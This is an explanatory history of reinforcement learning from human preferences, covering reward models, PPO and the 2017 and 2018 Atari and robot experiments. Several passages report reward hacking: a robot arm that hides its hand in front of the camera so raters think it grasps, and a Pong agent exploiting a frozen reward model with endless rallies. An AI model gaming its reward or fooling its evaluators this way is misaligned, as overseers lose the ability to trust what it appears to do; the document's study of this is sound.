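# Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: from Atari games and simulated robots to language models

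## Sequential decisions, learned rewards and language models as policies

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a neural network toward a goal that nobody has written as a formula. People compare pairs of examples of the network's behavior and pick the better one in each. A second network learns from those choices to score behavior, and training then adjusts the first network to get higher scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. From 2019 researchers applied the same idea to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became a standard step in building chat assistants.

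A video game and a chat assistant pose different problems for a learning algorithm, and the differences are easier to see after examining one game in detail.

### Pong as a decision problem

Pong is a simplified form of table tennis with two paddles and a ball. In the Atari version, the game controls the left paddle and the learner controls the right one. The learner gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses a point when the ball passes its own.

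Reinforcement learning describes such a game in a few terms. The state is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the paddles and the ball and the direction the ball is traveling. (A single image does not show the ball's direction, so Christiano and colleagues gave their networks the last four frames together.) An action is a move of the paddle, up or down. The policy is the network in training. It takes the state as input and assigns each action a probability, perhaps 30% to up and 70% to down, and the software picks a move at random with those probabilities. The reward is a number that arrives after each action: +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, and 0 on most steps, when the ball is in flight.

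The environment dynamics are the rules that determine how the policy's action changes the situation it acts in next. In Pong, these include how the ball bounces and how the opposing paddle behaves. The policy can move its own paddle but has no control over either of these.

Formally, this arrangement is a Markov decision process. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the usual definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a function p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next.

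The discount factor, written gamma (γ), is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Training aims at the discounted sum

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

and not at the next reward alone. With gamma at 0 a Pong policy would learn almost nothing useful, since moving toward a distant ball earns no reward on that step. Christiano and colleagues set gamma to 0.99 for the Atari games. A point that arrives 100 steps later, roughly seven seconds of play, then counts for about 37% of its full value, and one that arrives 500 steps later for less than 1%. Gamma therefore sets a soft horizon, the number of later steps over which an action's consequences count. For the robots the team used 0.995, which spreads the same fading over about twice as many steps.

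Delayed rewards create a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the learner hits the ball at a sharp angle and the opponent misses it. While the ball crosses the screen, the policy makes perhaps twenty more moves that don't affect the point. The +1 reward then arrives with no indication of which move earned it.

The other difficulty is exploration. If a policy always repeats whatever has worked best so far, training can miss better actions, so the policy has to try some that look worse, even though this sometimes loses points. One simple rule is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time and the best-looking action otherwise. A policy that gives every action some probability explores without an extra rule, at least until training pushes those probabilities close to 0 and 1.

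A contextual bandit is a decision problem with one choice per situation, an immediate reward and no effect on later situations. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the context is whatever the player can see before choosing a lever. An example is a game that shows a single moment from a rally, accepts one move, gives a reward immediately and then shows an unrelated moment. The player still has to explore, because the reward for an untried move is unknown. But each reward depends only on the current situation and move, so there is no need for a discount factor or for dividing credit among earlier moves.

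### Changing a policy with rewards

Most of the systems in this history adjust the policy with a policy gradient method. The software plays for a while with the current policy, then raises the probability of actions that turned out well and lowers the probability of those that turned out badly. A crude version for Pong would play a hundred games, then make every move from the won games slightly more likely and every move from the lost games slightly less likely. Many good moves would become less likely because they were played in lost games, but over enough games these errors average out, because good moves turn up more often in wins.

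A value function is a learned estimate of the discounted future reward from a given state under the current policy, and it helps training assign credit and blame to actions more accurately. Training weights each action by its advantage, which is how much better things went than the value function predicted, so a point won from a bad position counts for more than one won from an easy position. The estimate also helps when rewards are delayed. When the paddle returns a difficult ball, the estimated value rises immediately, so the algorithm can credit the shot before the point is over.

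*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addressed a practical problem in this procedure. Playing a batch of games for a single small adjustment is wasteful, but making several adjustments on the same batch often changed the policy so much that its performance collapsed. The paper's algorithm, PPO, tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the batch was collected. Once this ratio has moved more than a set amount, typically 20%, in the direction that seems to increase reward, the objective stops rewarding further movement. For example, if the old policy moved up half the time in some state and moving up went well, a 20% limit means that raising that probability beyond 60% brings no further gain in the objective until new data is collected.

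On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the objective with this clipping averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, it averaged −0.39, which is negative only because it did very badly on one task. Schulman and colleagues also describe an optional entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out so that it continues to explore.

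### Learning the reward from comparisons

Unlike Pong, most tasks people want done have no built-in score. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function. A rough attempt often produces behavior that earns the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot rewarded when its camera image shows no crumbs would get the same reward for throwing a cloth over them as for cleaning them up.

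A program can learn from demonstrations by copying them or by inferring a reward that would explain them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods need somebody who can perform the task, which is a problem when the learner is a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a person's. Judging the robot's behavior is easier, and a person could in principle watch it and supply the reward directly, but deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and somebody would have to watch all of it. With a reward model, people judge only a small sample of the behavior, and a network learns to predict their judgments and scores the rest.

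Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than mark them out of ten, because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. Marking requires the rater to use the same scale for every clip, which comparing does not.

To get from choices to scores they used a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give item A a score s(A) and item B a score s(B). The model then sets

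P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))]

The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Training infers the scores from the recorded choices by adjusting the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. The algorithm does this by minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms of their probabilities. A choice the model gave a probability of 88% adds 0.13 to this total, while one it gave 12% adds 2.1, so surprising judgments have the most influence on the model. Disagreement among raters also helps determine how far apart the scores should be, which an order of preference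 alone can't do. If raters split 73 to 27 over many comparisons of the same pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. The model also assumes that the choices reflect a single scale, so it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

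Researchers had tried learning from human judgments before 2017, on small problems. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an expert rank each new demonstration by the agent against the best one so far. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, getting a car out of a valley and a model of cancer treatment. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used comparisons of short runs that began in the same state, though a program replaced the expert in their four benchmark problems. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2008. As Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a trainer marks single actions as good, neutral or bad, and the agent picks the action it predicts the trainer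 would mark highest.

The 2017 advance over this earlier work was mainly one of scale. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, with less than ten times the human effort.

### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

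In the terms used for Pong, the state is the text so far, including the user's prompt. The action is the next token, and the policy is the model's table of probabilities for that token. The next state is the old text plus the new token. In Pong, the next state also depends on where the ball goes, which the policy's action alone doesn't determine. When a language model emits the word "rocket", the next state is always the same text with "rocket" on the end, so nothing outside the policy affects the transition.

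The reward also differs. Because people compare whole responses, the reward model gives one score to a finished response and none to its separate tokens. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) uses the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old." One response describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing. The other describes people building a special rocket, walking around on the moon and coming home safely. A person picks the better response, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies as before, with whole responses as the items.

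A language model's response can be treated as a sequence of perhaps a hundred decisions with a single reward at the end, or as one action taken in the situation given by the prompt, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. Lambert takes the second view and describes RLHF as having no environment, since the prompts come from a dataset. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent under certain conditions.

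With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bandit has about 10^470 levers, one for each possible response of 100 tokens, and nearly all of these responses are gibberish. Training can still work because the model has already learned from ordinary text and puts most of its probability on responses that at least make sense, whereas a Pong policy normally starts from random moves.

Outside dynamics can return when the context includes text that the policy did not choose, such as a user's replies in a longer conversation or the output of a search engine or other tool that the model calls.

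Five features of the 2017 design are worth following through the move to text:

- Many-step control: an action affects which situations come later, and training counts those later consequences.
- Outside dynamics: something beyond the policy's control, such as a ball or an opponent, helps to determine the next situation.
- Exploration: the policy has to try behavior that does not yet look best in order to find better behavior.
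- Online feedback: people compare examples of the current policy's behavior while training goes on. Fresh outputs from the current policy do not amount to online feedback by themselves, since a reward model can score them without anybody looking.
- A changing reward model: new comparisons keep altering the scores, so the policy trains toward a moving target. The alternative is a frozen reward model, which stays the same for as long as the policy trains against it.

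## 2017: Atari games and simulated robots learned from comparisons of short clips

Christiano and colleagues tested whether human comparisons could completely replace the reward in tasks that need deep reinforcement learning. They used seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks with built-in rewards, and hid those rewards from the agents. They could then score each agent by the hidden reward and compare it with an agent trained directly on that reward. They also taught agents three behaviors that had no built-in reward, including a backflip.

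### Three processes running at once

Training consists of three processes that run at the same time without waiting for each other. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy plays sixteen copies of an Atari game, the reward model supplies a reward for every step, and a policy gradient method adjusts the policy to increase the discounted sum of those rewards. The second process cuts clips from the latest play and sends pairs of them to a person, who can answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The third fits the reward model to the answers collected so far and keeps sending the updated model to the first process.

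An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or about 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second, which the computer completed in roughly a day. During the run, people compared 5,500 pairs of clips, totaling about five hours of play, or half a percent of the run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Because the two costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further.

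The team collected comparisons more often early in training than later. For each game, they first collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, which moves more or less at random, and trained the reward model on those before the policy began to learn. Otherwise, the policy might have learned lasting bad behavior from an inaccurate reward model. After that, the rate of new comparisons fell roughly in proportion to 5/(T + 5), where T is the number of frames so far in millions. It had halved after 5 million frames and was down to a tenth after 45 million. With real people the schedule was only approximate, because contractors worked at uneven hours. The reward model had to be good early on, but it also needed new labels later, as the policy improved and reached situations that nobody had judged. The team trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, because a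 large stock of old labels would have outweighed the new ones.

Because the reward model keeps changing, the same move in the same situation can earn a different reward later in training. The team chose policy gradient methods because other researchers had already used them successfully with changing rewards. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. TRPO, like its successor PPO, limits how much each update can change the policy. Both A2C and TRPO learn from newly collected experience and then discard it.

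Other algorithms store old play and learn from it many times, so the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used such an algorithm to train simulated robots on the preferences of several teachers at once, and recomputed every stored reward after each update to the reward models. Skipping this step lowered the scores modestly.

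### From a choice between clips to a reward for each step

A person judges a whole clip, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two by giving each clip a score equal to the sum of its step rewards. For a clip of k steps,

R(clip) = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(k)

and these sums serve as the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the step rewards add up to 1.2 for clip 1 and 0.2 for clip 2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives clip 1 a probability P of 0.73 of winning the comparison.

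The team then made an allowance for human error. They assumed that 10% of answers are random, so that the predicted probability becomes

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5

which lowers 0.73 to 0.71. The change is small here but large for lopsided pairs. If the two sums differ by 6, the plain formula gives the worse clip a chance of only 0.25%, so a person who presses the wrong key adds 6.0 to the total that training tries to minimize. With the correction, the same slip adds about 3. People go on making a few mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, and the plain formula does not allow for this.

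Training minimizes the loss

loss = − Σ [μ₁ log P′(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P′(clip 2 preferred)]

summed over all the recorded comparisons. The weights μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if the person chose clip 2, and one half each for a tie. The software throws away pairs marked "can't tell". In the example with sums of 1.2 and 0.2, the pair adds 0.35 to the loss if the person picks clip 1 and 1.23 if the person picks clip 2.

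A choice between two clips of 25 steps doesn't show which steps mattered. Each choice raises the rewards of all the steps in the winning clip and lowers those of all the steps in the losing one. Differences between steps emerge over thousands of comparisons. In Pong, images of the ball passing the opponent's paddle appear mostly in winning clips, so their reward rises. Images of the ball in mid-court appear about equally often in winning and losing clips, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel. The formula doesn't discount rewards within a clip, so a point won in the first half second counts as much as one won in the last.

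The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, with about 37% of the data held back to test it. When a network did much better on its training data than on the held-back data, the software increased a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting. The reward for each step was the average of the three outputs after they were put on a common scale.

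### Choosing which clips to compare

The three networks also gave the team a simple way to choose informative pairs of clips to show people. The software drew ten times as many pairs as people would see, had each network predict the winner of each pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A pair is likely to be kept if the three networks give the left clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If all three give 0.5, the answer is just as hard to predict, but the software passes over the pair because every network rates the clips as about equal.

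Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation and wrote that the ideal would be to estimate how valuable each answer is likely to be. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe disagreement within an ensemble as still the most common way to choose questions by uncertainty. Their alternative is information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward model itself:

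information gain = H(answer) − average over reward models of H(answer according to that model)

H is entropy, the uncertainty of an outcome in bits. Suppose two equally plausible reward models give the left clip probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 of being preferred in one pair, and 0.99 and 0.80 in another. The models disagree by about the same amount in both pairs, but the information gain is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.08 bits for the second. If the person prefers the right clip in the second pair, the model that gave that answer a probability of 0.20 becomes twenty times as plausible as the model that gave it 0.01.

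There is only weak evidence that choosing questions by disagreement helps. Christiano and colleagues got better results on some tasks when they picked pairs at random. The programmer Matthew Rahtz, who built an independent version of the system and described it in *Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also had more success with random pairs in early experiments and ran everything with a single network. Rahtz wondered whether disagreement picks out too many strange clips, leaving too few comparisons of ordinary ones. In the robot tasks that Adikari and colleagues studied, selection by uncertainty was only modestly better than random choice. *PB²* (2025) reports that reward ensembles of this type also lose their diversity quickly. Once the networks make nearly the same predictions, their disagreement is of little use for choosing pairs.

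### Short clips and longer horizons

Clips lasted 25 steps (1.7 seconds) in the Atari games and 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks. People took a while to understand what was happening in even a very short clip, so shortening it further saved them little time. Above a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest length at which this was true. Longer clips were more useful to the reward model per clip, but less useful per frame. In the robot tasks, comparing single steps instead of clips led to much worse performance for the same number of comparisons.

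Contractors were told to decide based only on what they saw in the clip, and not to consider how the agent had got into its situation, whether it had more lives left, or whether it had reached a later level. They were not asked to predict what would happen next.

Training, however, took account of consequences well beyond the end of a clip. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that using a discount factor γ below 1 amounts to dropping effects that come much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action. This horizon was about 100 steps for the Atari games and 200 for the robots.

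| | Atari games | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | A2C | TRPO |
| Clip shown to people | 25 steps (1.7 seconds) | 15 to 60 steps (1.5 seconds) |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Approximate horizon | 100 steps (7 seconds) | 200 steps (5 to 20 seconds) |
| Horizon in clips | 4 | 3 to 13 |
| Human comparisons per task | 5,500 | 700 |
| Share collected before training | 9% | 25% |

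The learning algorithm linked actions in one clip to their consequences in later ones. In the game Seaquest, for example, a submarine shoots fish and has to surface for air. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which the submarine shoots a fish to one in which it runs out of air. From comparisons like this, the reward model learns to give a low reward to the moment when the air runs out. To avoid that moment, the submarine would have had to start rising several seconds earlier, but no one needs to have judged that earlier point. The value function learns that being deep down with little air usually leads to a low reward. Moves that lead there then get a negative advantage, and the policy makes them less often.

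The A2C formula shows how much depends on the value function. The software updated the Atari policy after every five steps, a third of a second of play, using the advantage estimate

A = r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + γ³ r(4) + γ⁴ r(5) + γ⁵ V(situation after step 5) − V(situation before step 1)

where V is the value function. Only five rewards appear in it, fewer than in a single clip. Everything later is contained in the term V(situation after step 5). That estimate learned in turn from the five steps after it, so news of a reward travels backward a few steps at a time over many updates. For the robots, the team used the method of Schulman and colleagues, which blends estimates based on different numbers of observed steps. With the settings for these tasks, observed rewards dominate for about 30 steps and the value function covers the rest of the 200.

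In practice the reward model also learned some foresight. Christiano and colleagues noted that it tended to reward behavior that usually comes just before something good. Rahtz saw signs of this in Pong, where the learned reward seemed to include a small bonus whenever the paddle hit the ball. The synthetic labels in that experiment came from the game's own score, which has no such bonus. But a hit and the point that follows it can fall in the same clip, so the reward model could not reliably separate them. An early reward like this helps the policy because it shortens the delay that the value function has to bridge.

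More recent work has studied the choice of clip length itself. *SP3O* (2026) analyzes a setting in which judges also consider how promising a clip's final situation looks. With very short clips, their judgments depend almost entirely on that forecast, which people make badly. Long clips yield fewer comparisons from a fixed amount of footage, and each comparison is noisier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that comparing complete runs makes it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit. Adikari and colleagues found that clip length affected their robots' performance more than the choice of questions did.

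### Outside dynamics and exploration

The environment dynamics limited which clips people could see. In the earlier experiments by Wilson and colleagues, both runs in a comparison began in the same state, so any difference came from the behavior. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could restart a game or robot from a chosen state, and they note in the published version of their paper that two clips almost never began in the same situation. A person might therefore have to compare good play from a bad position with mediocre play from a good one. Without such restarts, people could also judge the later stages of a game only after the policy had reached them, so they saw no clips of the second level if the policy never cleared the first.

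The team blacked out the on-screen score, the count of remaining enemies in BeamRider, and the speedometer in Enduro so that the agents could not learn the goal from the environment instead of from the comparisons.

A less obvious way to leak information about the task is through how episodes end. In the standard robot tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over. If rewards are positive on average, a robot that falls loses the reward it would have collected afterward, so it has a reason to stay upright even without human feedback about falling. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, so this effect is too. With negative rewards, the robot would do best to fall over as soon as possible. The team therefore replaced the early endings in the robot tasks with a penalty for leaving the normal range, which the agent had to learn like any other part of the reward. They also dropped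 the standard penalty for using a lot of force, because force is invisible in a video. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the learning algorithm wasn't told and treated the run as one endless episode.

Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus to keep the policies exploring. The bonus was already standard in A2C, whose inventors, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), had found in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it stops a policy from settling too early on one action in each situation. For TRPO, the entropy bonus was the only setting that Christiano's team changed from its usual value. TRPO's limit on the size of each update is normally enough to keep the policy varied while it learns from a fixed reward. But when the reward model changes during training, a policy that has narrowed its choices to suit the current model may no longer try actions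 that a later one would score highly.

Neither of these techniques was enough for Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking. Mnih and colleagues had trained three versions of A3C, the original form of A2C, on Enduro, and all three scored about −82. An older algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), scored 476. Random steering and acceleration almost never take the car past another one, so a policy that starts out at random has almost no successes to learn from. Synthetic labels based on the game's score didn't help much, because the score also rewards only overtaking.

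With human labels, the agent did about as well as DQN. The contractors were told to favor clips in which the car passed others and was not passed, but they also favored clips in which it was merely getting closer to passing. Random play produces clips like that, so the policy could improve in small stages, each with its own reward, until it was overtaking. Human feedback helped in this case by rewarding behavior that the policy's own exploration could reach, not by making the policy try anything new.

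### Results with human labels

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the robot tasks in three ways: from 700 human comparisons, from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic ones, and by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. A program generated the synthetic comparisons by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective, depending on the task.

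With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd because the labels contained no information that the true reward lacked. The team suggested, as with Pong, that the learned reward helps because it arrives earlier. The published version adds that small differences in the scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus might also explain the result. Human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones on one robot, the four-legged Ant. The human labelers were told to put standing upright first, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it worked less well.

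The Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough for agents to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents took longer to get near that level. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached it, though they improved a good deal. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, they scored 20, or 50 with enough labels. A3C had scored over 500 in tests by Mnih and colleagues, which used a somewhat different procedure.

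On most games, 5,500 human labels produced results similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of synthetic labels. Often the results were comparable to those from 40% fewer synthetic labels. The team suggested that this might be due to labeling mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, or bursts of labeling that concentrated many labels on one short stretch of training.

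Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colors, and with human labels the agent never learned to finish the first level. Synthetic labels eventually worked, so the method could represent the goal. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to watch. DeepMind's account of the project, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), says the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout, but *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports partial progress on Breakout with synthetic labels.

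The three new behaviors are closer to the method's purpose, because they had no existing reward function. The researchers gave the feedback themselves. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned from 900 comparisons to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and a few other quantities. It produced a much less elegant backflip.

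A two-legged robot learned to run forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although the game gives no points for staying level. It stayed level much of the time but had trouble when the background changed.

Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average five runs on each robot task and three on each Atari game. Reinforcement learning can give very different results when the same experiment starts from different random numbers. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz reports three more runs with settings that had already worked on the simplest test, moving a dot to the center of a square. Only one succeeded. The failure on Qbert or the success on Enduro could therefore be partly luck. The overall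 finding that human labels are somewhat less useful than perfect ones is more reliable because it rests on many tasks.

Rahtz's reproduction adds some support for the Enduro result in which the car stays level with others. Rahtz got this to work with human labels, in a version of the game modified to keep the weather constant, and also got Pong to work with synthetic labels. Both worked without the ensemble, the falling rate of questions or the 10% allowance for errors, so the method could probably do without these parts of the 2017 design on easier tasks.

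Good labels also depend on what a person can see in a video. OpenAI describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it were grasping. The people judging the clips could not tell the difference, so more of their feedback would only have reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

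### Asking questions only at the start

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. All of these tests used synthetic labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. In one test, the reward model learned from the true total reward of each clip instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Rewards there varied a lot in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires the model to get the difference between two clips roughly right. Neither approach was consistently better on the Atari games, where the software had reduced every reward to its sign.

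One test changed only when the labels were collected. The reward model got nearly as many labels as usual, but they all concerned clips from the beginning of training. It was then frozen while the policy trained against it. The results were poor, and some of the behavior was bizarre. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies.

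Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a change in the situations the policy encounters. A policy that moves at random in Pong misses most balls and rarely scores. Clips from that stage show many lost points and few won ones, so a reward model trained on them can learn that missing the ball is bad but learn little about what a winning shot looks like. A policy trained on this incomplete reward stops missing and spends its time in long rallies, which hardly occurred in the labeled clips. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model's predictions in such situations are guesses, and some are too high. Training then pushes the policy toward the situations where the predicted reward is too high. In their example, hitting the ball back and forth had a higher predicted reward than winning the point.

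Online feedback breaks this pattern. Once the policy starts producing endless rallies, people are asked to compare clips of them with other clips. A person who sees a rally beside a clip in which the agent wins a point will choose the winning clip, and the next version of the reward model will score it higher. The policy's own exploration thus supplies the examples that correct its reward, as long as people keep judging them.

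The team concluded from this that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically." Later robot experiments by Adikari and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested an older method that infers rewards from demonstrations and then keeps them fixed. On a hopping robot, the method's scores rose until the middle of training and then steadily declined. They attribute the decline to the policy reaching situations that the rewards didn't cover.

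The Pong result is strong evidence against freezing a reward model trained only on clips of a beginner's play. It doesn't show what would happen if the frozen model were trained on clips from a more skilled policy. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) examined that question before language-model researchers began returning to fixed feedback in 2020.

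## 2018: Exploration and frozen reward models tested in nine Atari games

The reward model that Christiano and colleagues froze had learned only from a beginner's play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Borja Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI ran a similar test, but with reward models from complete, successful training runs. The test takes up about half a page, and the rest of the paper is mostly about exploration and how people can teach an agent by comparing clips when it never does anything worth preferring.

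The team kept six of the seven Atari games from 2017, dropping Space Invaders because they had no recorded human play for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are much harder to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of chambers, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps. Reaching the first key takes a series of moves, such as climbing down a ladder and then a rope, and a policy that moves at random can complete them all only by luck. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

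At that rate, only about one 25-step clip in 20,000 would show the character getting the key, and the first 500 comparisons contain 1,000 clips. People can't express a preference for getting the key if no clip shows it. A program that labels clips by the game's score does no better, because both clips in a comparison score zero and it records a tie. Training on ties leads the reward model to score everything the same, so it can't guide the policy.

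Ibarz and colleagues also thought comparisons were a slow way to communicate, conveying a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, while someone playing the game chooses among 18 actions 15 times a second. So they first trained the agent to imitate a person playing, then used comparisons to improve on the imitation.

### An agent that learns from recorded play

The team replaced the policy gradient methods used in 2017 with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). Hester, Vecerik and colleagues had developed DQfD for games with a known score (*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, 2017). It extends DQN, an older algorithm that had done well on Enduro.

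DQfD is value-based. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterward. It has no separate policy network. The agent simply takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from a small share of random moves, which Ibarz and colleagues reduced from 10% to 1% early in training. Training moves each Q-value toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

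which is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The formula works no matter who chose the action, so the algorithm can learn from old experience, including a person's. The software kept the agent's last million steps and, permanently, all of the human play. It did not store rewards. Each time it drew some steps to learn from, it computed their rewards with the current reward model, so they were never out of date.

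Human recordings create a difficulty for Q-learning, because they show only the actions the person took. Nothing in them corrects the Q-values of the other actions, and the formula above picks out whichever of these happens to be highest. DQfD therefore adds an imitation loss for the recorded steps:

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, person's action)

Here m(a) is 0 for the person's action and, in the version Ibarz and colleagues used, 1 for every other action. Suppose the network gives the person's action a value of 2.0 and the next best action 1.5. The loss is (1.5 + 1) − 2.0 = 0.5. It is zero only when the value of the person's action exceeds every other action's value by at least 1.

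### The training protocol

Training went through these steps:

1. An expert game tester played each game three to nine times, for a total of between 12 and 84 minutes.
2. The agent trained on these recordings alone. The reward model was still untrained, so its small random outputs only added noise.
3. The agent played the game, and an annotator compared 500 random pairs of clips from this play.
4. In some experiments, the software also paired each of the 1,000 clips with a random clip of the human's play and recorded the human's clip as the winner. This produced 1,000 extra labels at no cost in human time.
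5. The reward model trained on all these labels, with the same formula as in 2017.
6. The agent trained on the recordings again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
7. The agent played 100,000 steps, the annotator compared random pairs of clips from them, and the reward model trained on all labels so far. The team repeated this step 500 times, for 50 million steps in total.

The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 6,300 of them spread over step 7 at a falling rate. Three smaller schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. A person labeling 750 an hour would need about nine hours to complete the full schedule, which covers less than 1% of the agent's experience.

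The reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, whereas in 2017 it had changed continuously. Contractors labeled clips only about every six hours, so human judgments arrived in roughly 40 batches per run. This was still online feedback, because each batch concerned the agent's recent behavior and affected the rest of its training. In most experiments, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. The team ran each of these experiments three times. Contractors supplied labels only in the setup that used demonstrations followed by comparisons, and only on the two larger labeling schedules.

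### What demonstrations added

With comparisons alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and in Hero more labels did not help. Demonstrations greatly improved results in all three games. They also helped in Qbert, where agents with demonstrations and the fewest labels beat agents with the most labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

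The table gives average scores for the human expert and two sets of agents. The first set was trained with demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic labels and the extra labels from step 4. The second set consists of DQfD agents that Hester and colleagues trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Human expert | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
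| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
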